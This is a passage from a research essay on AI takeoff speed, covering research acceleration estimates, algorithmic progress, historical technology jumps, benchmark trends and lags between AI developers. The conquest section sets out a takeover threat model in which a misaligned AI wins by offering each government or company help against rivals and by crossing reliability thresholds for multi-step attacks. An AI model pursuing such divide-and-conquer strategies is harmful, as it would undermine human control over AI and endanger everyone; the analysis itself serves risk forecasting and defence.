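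A *λ* of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Whitfill and Wu rule out values above 1 in their model, since researchers working in parallel duplicate effort. If *λ* is really 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. A more worrying possibility is that some of the progress credited to researchers came from growing compute, which would make *r* too high as well. Chan and colleagues raise this problem themselves, but they also list reasons why *r* could be too low, including that most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

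They call the evidence on compute mixed. They read Whitfill and Wu's results as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but say nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. Training runs that last three months or more could also slow progress, though developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

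Overall, they judge that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite in support the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the average gain since early 2025 fell short of the threshold. The review therefore shows that people inside the leading companies take this reading seriously, but it isn't a second, independent measurement.

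### Speedups measured inside AI companies

*My picture of the present in AI* estimated that in early 2026 AI was speeding up engineering work by 1.6 times, but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The second figure is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for only part of progress.

The most detailed measurement since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's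 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers.

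Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research labour must have increased to produce the doubling. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute growth did not speed up, algorithms must have improved about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times today, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

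The match is encouraging for Cotra's estimate but is little help in estimating the elasticity. Twelve times the labour would make algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, 2.4 times at two-thirds and 1.8 times at 0.5. Self-reports are far too rough to distinguish an elasticity of 1 from one of two-thirds, yet the two values imply very different futures. At two-thirds, research can never exceed four times its original pace without more chips, while at 1 it has no such limit. Davidson (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. METR's finding is evidence against the most extreme view, on which extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace.

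Even the case against the extreme view depends on how much compute went into experiments. METR excluded faster growth in *training* compute, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress would therefore take 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubled. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%.

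Another explanation for the speedup does not involve AI doing research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this change. Anthropic's progress shows one similar break, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique on a large scale a year later. This would also explain why the speedup looks smaller when METR includes every developer. METR thinks that other factors contributed in late 2025, but it attributes the continuing acceleration to AI, based on evidence that it could not publish.

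If Anthropic caught up on a technique that OpenAI already had, the acceleration is an example of competitors staying level with one another. But if Anthropic's own AI caused the acceleration, the company has an advantage over rivals that grows as its best unreleased model improves.

### How much progress has come from algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in December 2026 that suggest computing power is not the main limit on AI research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. If compute were the main limit, one would expect the best models to come from ever larger training runs, but Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.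 Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the total includes the later stages of training. A commenter there noted that the largest models may have used more computing power, since Anthropic's claim covers only "most" models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), expects progress to keep accelerating as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs barely grow.

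These figures weaken the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model. If the largest runs stop growing while a company keeps adding chips, it can run more frontier-scale experiments every year. But research may still need a lot of compute. A training run of 10^26 operations may follow many experiments that this total doesn't include, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

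*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an outside estimate of algorithmic progress. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so no single test can track a long trend. Ho and colleagues used results from models that had taken several tests to put every model's ability and every test's difficulty on one scale, without assuming anything about how ability grows with time or compute. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given ability halved roughly every 4.5 months, or a gain in efficiency of about sixfold a year.

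Other methods give very different rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year (2025)* contrasts an older estimate of about threefold a year, for 2012 to 2023, with 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures come from a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute to date, and they include gains from later training. They therefore describe how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls, which is closer to a follower's problem than a leader's. At 16-fold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's model from a year ago.

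The pace may also have changed in 2026. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Better algorithms, more data or more compute could all lower the loss, so the curve alone doesn't identify the cause. It also doesn't capture changes made after pretraining. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with published weights, ability rises about half as fast as the overall trend even when pretraining loss stays the same.

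### Algorithmic gains that needed more compute

The sixfold estimate would overstate what a developer could achieve with a fixed stock of chips if the best algorithms work only at large scale. The standard example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with the size of the training run. A developer who had invented it but never bought more chips would have gained much less from it.

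Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a hypothetical example to show how this inflates *r*. Researchers discover a technique when training runs use 10^22 operations, and at that scale it makes training 1.1 times as efficient. By the time anyone measures its value, runs use 10^25 operations and the technique makes training four times as efficient. An economist who credits the whole gain to research will conclude that research is far more productive than it would be with compute held fixed.

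Davidson thinks the bias is small when companies measure progress over short periods. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match this smaller model, the gain on fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

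Correcting the growth from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers *r* by about a quarter, because *r* compares rates of exponential growth. The same correction would lower the historical estimate of 1.9 to about 1.4, which is still well above the threshold, and the estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is below it. The bias could be larger in estimates that span many years, during which compute grew by many orders of magnitude.

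The historical record can't show whether computing power limits AI research, because compute and algorithms improved together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. The model fits the steady growth from 2019 to 2025 in both compute and the length of tasks AI could complete, but a model in which researchers' ideas drove most of the progress could fit the same two trends.

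### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

An experiment would have to change one input while holding the other fixed. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials, and METR has already piloted a suitable format. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned researchers either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. METR did not design the pilot to measure the value of extra chips.

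A trial to measure the elasticity could give some teams ten times the AI labour, some ten times the chips, some both and some neither. If labour and chips have equal weight, ten times the labour alone should multiply progress by 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 3.2 at 1 and by 4.6 at 2.58. But a result of 1.8 could also arise at an elasticity of 1 if labour had a weight of one-quarter and chips three-quarters. The teams with extra chips would distinguish these two cases, because ten times the chips would multiply progress by 5.6 with the unequal weights but by only 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights. The teams with more of both would show how much progress is lost to duplicated work.

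To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the organisers would also have to vary the size of the model that the teams are trying to improve. If teams with the same chips make as much progress on a model 100 times larger, experiments don't have to grow as frontier models do. The organisers would then have to check that improvements found in small experiments still work in the large model.

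AI companies could partly answer this question from their own records. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments, and chips for running AI systems that do research. Davidson wants the companies to publish the comparison of old and new algorithms at fixed compute.

Trials would detect a severe bottleneck much more easily than a mild one. Ten times the labour multiplies output by 2.9 at an elasticity of 0.9 and by 3.2 at an elasticity of 1, and a small trial could easily miss that difference. The gap becomes wide only with hundreds or thousands of times the labour, which a company would first have in the middle of a software-driven speedup.

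## Past jumps in technology and in AI test scores

Company data can't yet show how abruptly AI will improve, but other technologies give a rough idea of how often progress jumps. The main evidence comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty (AI Impacts, 2019). They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors. Because they looked for jumps, their counts are at best an upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

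The researchers measured each jump in years. For every new record, they calculated how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach it, then subtracted the time that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new device reached 800. The earlier trend would have taken 100 years to add those 200 units, so the jump was 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years, called those of a century or more "large", and called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to lie clearly outside it.

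Researchers found 88 jumps of ten or more years of progress, which came from 63 separate events. Only ten of these events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
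| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
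| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculated that 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump, and that these jumps made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The chance of a jump in any given year was about 0.1%. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies, but guessed that only about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

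### Where the jumps came from

Many of the jumps were in a single feature of a product, and the product's overall benefit grew much less. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Trends in features such as ship size had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends.

Some jumps in one quantity happened when a different quantity crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners a few years later. Aeroplanes then became steadily faster, but they didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as ships. Similarly, a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent.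 Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump.

AI may have a similar threshold for reliability. An agent that makes a serious mistake every hour can't carry out a month-long plan, however good it is at the individual steps. Once it became reliable enough, it could use all the skills it had built up over years to carry out such plans. Rivals and defenders could see this coming if they measured reliability as well as skill.

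The size of a jump also depends on the curve people expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve, and by that standard it was only 11 to 13 years early. A hyperbolic takeoff could therefore include enormous increases in ability without any jump, as measured by this method.

Jumps tended to coincide with lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would suggest that faster growth will follow. That faster growth would matter more to followers and defenders than a single step they can copy.

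AI Impacts' follow-up, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, gives more support to the crowded-world argument. In most of its cases, the first version of a new technology was barely usable, which gave other people time to respond before a good one appeared. The clearest exception is the atomic bomb. Its materials were so scarce and expensive that the designers had a strong reason to make the first ones work as weapons, whereas the builders of the first laser could accept a nearly useless prototype. One commenter objected that a historian who is free to choose the measure and period can make any technology's progress look smooth. Even if an AI improved itself to superintelligence in a day, someone could plot each version and find that it was only a little better than the last.

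AI Impacts also looked at AI trends in chess and image recognition, and found no jump worth ten or more years of progress in either. This is weak reassurance, because AI can improve a great deal in less than ten years. If ability grows sixfold a year, a jump worth two years of progress would make the leader 36 times as capable, but would be too small for the study to count.

AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for cases that would fail Christiano's test of a slow takeoff because output doubled quickly with no slower doubling first. It found two apparent cases. Output probably doubled unusually fast at some point between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. It also doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The Industrial Revolution passed the test. However, estimates of prehistoric output are very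 rough, and two or three great economic transitions are too few to give a useful estimate of how often such jumps occur.

### Military leads and conquest

A jump threatens the rest of the world only if its owner can use it to take control. Kokotajlo's argument about hoarded ideas assumed that 30 years of progress would be enough to do this, and he drew on military history to support it. He claimed that steamships made the fleets of 1850 obsolete, in the sense that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. Those steamships became obsolete in the same sense about a decade later, and the pattern continued with later battleships. He made a similar claim about fighter aircraft 30 years apart, where only ammunition would limit the newer planes.

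Kokotajlo also thought that any great power of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. He admits he is no historian, and nobody can test how a war between forces from 1939 and 1910 would go. But even if he is right, no country ever got 30 years ahead of the other leading powers, and those powers restrained one another. His examples support both the claim that a long lead would be decisive and the claim that close rivals can prevent one.

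The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century are harder to reconcile with the crowded-world argument, because small forces won with moderate advantages. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men by Kokotajlo's count, or 600 according to Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec capital, a city of over 200,000 people, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage and ruled through him. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European troops.

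Technology helped all three but did not make them invincible. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, but in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo notes that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many of the men gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. They were nearly wiped out several times. Afonso's ships and cannon were somewhat better than his enemies', though in several battles the enemy had more cannon. Kokotajlo thinks much of the conquerors' remaining advantage came from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for generations, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, whereas the Inca emperor had no reason to expect a kidnapping at a peaceful meeting.

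The importance of disease is disputed. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* holds that smallpox contributed as much to the fall of the Aztec capital as military resources and strategy did. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had ruled the city through its captive emperor, and that it also killed Cortés's allies. Disease probably mattered more in Peru, where smallpox had set off a civil war by killing the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived. Afonso had no help from an epidemic, but he wanted to hold ports rather than rule whole empires, so his case is the furthest of the three from a complete takeover.

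Cortés could not have won without local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo concluded that a military takeover is largely a matter of diplomacy, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle and the conqueror never has to face everyone at once. A commenter added that the peoples of the region were hostile to one another and wanted help against the strongest local power. They formed a coalition against the Aztecs, whom they thought were the greatest threat, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled their allies too.

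This is the best historical evidence against the fifth premise of the crowded-world argument, that enough of the other parties will resist. An AI could likewise offer each government or company help against the rival it already fears. An important difference is that in Mexico, as with chimpanzees and humans, the advantage arose between populations that had long been separate, so the defenders could not have copied Spanish weapons or studied Spanish methods in advance. In a crowded AI world, developers a few months apart use much the same technology, and many people already expect an AI to try to divide its opponents. Kokotajlo also chose the three cases because the conquerors succeeded, so the cases show that such conquests are possible but provide little evidence of how often attempts fail.

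### The American nuclear monopoly

The development of nuclear weapons was the largest of the ten jumps on AI Impacts' measure. Over about a thousand years, conventional explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, yet in that time the Soviet Union strengthened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

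One reason is that energy per weight is not the same as military power. For most of the period, the United States had few bombs and had to deliver them with slow propeller-driven aircraft. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. In the earlier formulas, *M*, the advantage an attacker needs in a given quantity, can be large even when the attacker is thousands of times ahead in that quantity.

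Another reason is that American leaders did not try to conquer the world. We can't tell from this case whether an attempt would have failed, and a misaligned AI might not hold back. But the case does show that copying can take years, even with the help of spies.

### When smooth progress looks like a jump

AI's record seems full of sudden gains partly because many tests make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model scores only if it gets every step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves about 3% of such problems. At 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. A gradual improvement in the underlying skill has raised the test score from 3% to 90%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a hidden score rises steadily as a model grows and the published result changes from fail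 to pass when that score crosses a threshold.

This was the central issue in a dispute that began in 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues had reported *emergent abilities* in language models, including multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition as performance that is no better than chance until a model reaches a certain scale, and much better after that. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps might be a mirage produced by the scoring. When they replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, such as the probability a model gave to the right answer, most of the curves became smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

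The mirage explanation accounts for many reported jumps, but later experiments found some that remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams. Even on continuous measures, the models improved markedly only after their pretraining loss, the error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point. On additions longer than those they had trained on, the models fell into separate good and bad groups, even under a continuous score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists further exceptions in arithmetic and translation.

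For takeover risk, the pass-or-fail score is sometimes the one that matters. If an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% increases the chance of success from 11% to 60%. Continuous measures can warn of this jump while the attack still usually fails. A follower whose skill grows in the same way will make the same jump after its usual delay.

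### Two tests that models solved within months

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 30-point difference shows that scores depend on the software around a model as well as on the model. More than one company made large gains on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in the same month, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

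Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose similarly over a slightly longer period. The best model scored about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures are not exactly comparable because of the revision, but it could hardly explain most of the rise.

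Neither result requires a jump in general ability. For each test in its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating models' scores to their overall ability. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in ability takes models from failing almost everything to passing almost everything. If each extra index point multiplied a model's odds of solving a problem by 1.65, and the best models gained 14 points a year, the recent pace, a score of 1% would become 5.5% after three months, 25% after six, 66% after nine and 92% after a year. The 1.65 is invented, but the example shows that steady progress can produce a rise much like the one on ARC-AGI-3. Finding out whether progress was in fact steady requires measures that combine many tests.

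### The trend beneath the tests

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four such measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete), and an index of mathematics tests that includes FrontierMath. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

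The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch warns that the other three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have trained their models hardest. They are therefore not independent evidence that AI is improving faster at every skill, and one such as negotiating with allies could be improving much more slowly.

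By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models had gained 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, dated the change to April 2024 and found a rise from about 8 points a year to about 15. The exact date is uncertain, and so is the cause, because companies changed several things at about the same time. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

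The most prominent recent jump in the scores came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, beating the record of 130 set in June. By AI Impacts' method, that put it roughly ten months ahead of the old trend of 6 points a year. The margin of error on o1-mini's score is several points, so the true figure could be a few months or more than a year, but either would be far below the ten-year minimum in AI Impacts' study. From the start of 2025 to June 2026, no new record on the index beat the last by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new pace.

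The index covers released models, and a company may have a better one it hasn't released. Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, looked as if it might represent six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested several explanations, including chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, and Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index.

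A rival view is that AI progress is a series of S-curves, in which each new method brings rapid improvement that then levels off. On this basis, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) predicted in February that progress would soon plateau unless developers made another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. The record on Epoch's index rose six points in the next four months, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 followed in November. Progress has not plateaued, though overlapping S-curves could still explain why the trend's slope changed in 2024.

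The increase in pace matters more to the crowded-world argument than the jump does. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If rivals and defenders together need 18 months to respond, the best models would gain 9 points in that time at the old pace and 21 at the new one, enough to handle tasks about 3.5 times as long and about 18 times as long, respectively. The jump was only about five points, or one doubling, and about four months later DeepSeek released a model that scored higher than o1-mini.

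## Measured leads between AI developers

The eighteen-month delay is an assumption. The rivals' part is easier to estimate than the defenders', because AI companies release their models on known dates and outsiders can test them. Researchers usually take a follower's new model, find the leader's first model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases.

### The leading companies

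This method gives short leads on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 in August 2025, and Google took 103 days to beat it with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that beat the record. Google passed them two weeks later, and OpenAI passed Google two weeks after that. OpenAI then stayed ahead of every other released model for at least seven weeks.

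Anthropic was five and a half months behind in September 2025, three and a half in November and roughly level in February 2026. Meta was two months behind in April 2026. Many of these differences are smaller than the index's margin of error, so we can't tell from them who led in a given week. But between August 2025 and April 2026, no company held the record for as long as four months.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs the other widely used ranking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine sets of tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. First place changed hands twice in about three weeks in the autumn of 2026.

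At the start of September, Google seemed to have fallen behind. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that Google had still not released its new flagship model. A few days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were tied for the lead. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, nine points above the model it replaced. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. Artificial Analysis found it slightly better than Carbon, and it came third.

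Companies usually need months to train a leading model, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't have built theirs in response to Carbon. Google had opened Carbon only to selected users, so rivals also had little chance to learn from it. The quick reversal is therefore evidence that the three companies were already close, not that they copy one another within weeks.

### Open-weight models

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A hospital, a small government or an attacker can use such a model without a leading company's permission. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

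Several groups have measured how far open models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated that figure in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the matching rule to the Artificial Analysis index. Two government bodies have also run tests. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its findings in CAISI (2026), on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later measurements of narrower skills.

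| Evaluator and date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
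| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the matching rule. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the next record by a closed model was Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 that November. The rule matches Kimi K2.6 with the higher-scoring Gemini 3 Pro, which puts it five months behind. A straight line between the two closed models' scores reaches 151.6 in late September, which would put Kimi K2.6 nearly seven months behind.

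Epoch's average has the same problem. Edwards and Emberson equate the four-month lag with eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that gain, and at the recent pace of 14 points a year it would take almost seven months. Open-weight developers therefore probably need more than four months to reach the leader's current level.

CAISI uses a more elaborate version of the method. Like Ho and colleagues, it puts models' ability and the difficulty of tests on a single scale, where every 400 points of ability multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI then looked for when American models had been at DeepSeek's level. The nearest match was GPT-5, from eight months earlier.

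### Public and private tests

The choice of tests affects the measured lead even more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, its model was about level with American models only two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen. On a public set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

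*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 tests, open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. Old public tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, and developers can train on similar material. The private figures are probably the better guide to takeover and defence, because both would involve problems nobody has practised on.

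The evaluators have interests too. A Chinese developer sells more if its model looks level with the best. CAISI belongs to a government that restricts chip exports to China, and an eight-month lag suggests that the restrictions work. However, CAISI chose its tests in advance, which limits how much this interest could have influenced the result. UK AISI wants organisations to strengthen their computer security quickly, and a short lag supports that message. UK AISI also reported that its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly.

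### What keeps followers close

In early June 2026, two companies had a model that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-July, six did, including Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That four more companies reached this level in about six weeks suggests that developers share much of the knowledge needed to do so. Ideas spread through published papers and staff who change employers, but the measured lags do not distinguish these channels from independent discovery.

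Released models spread ability more directly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Fugu Ultra, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that passes work between publicly available models. Sakana says the system can match Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Sakana has a commercial interest in this claim, but its approach requires no frontier training run.

*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as OpenAI says DeepSeek did. According to Axios, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot in February 2026 of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both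 sides have a stake in this question, because the answer affects how much credit Chinese engineers get and how strong the case is for cutting off their access.

Distillation may copy some skills better than others. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, but American and British evaluators found it far behind the leading American models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible explanation for the gap.

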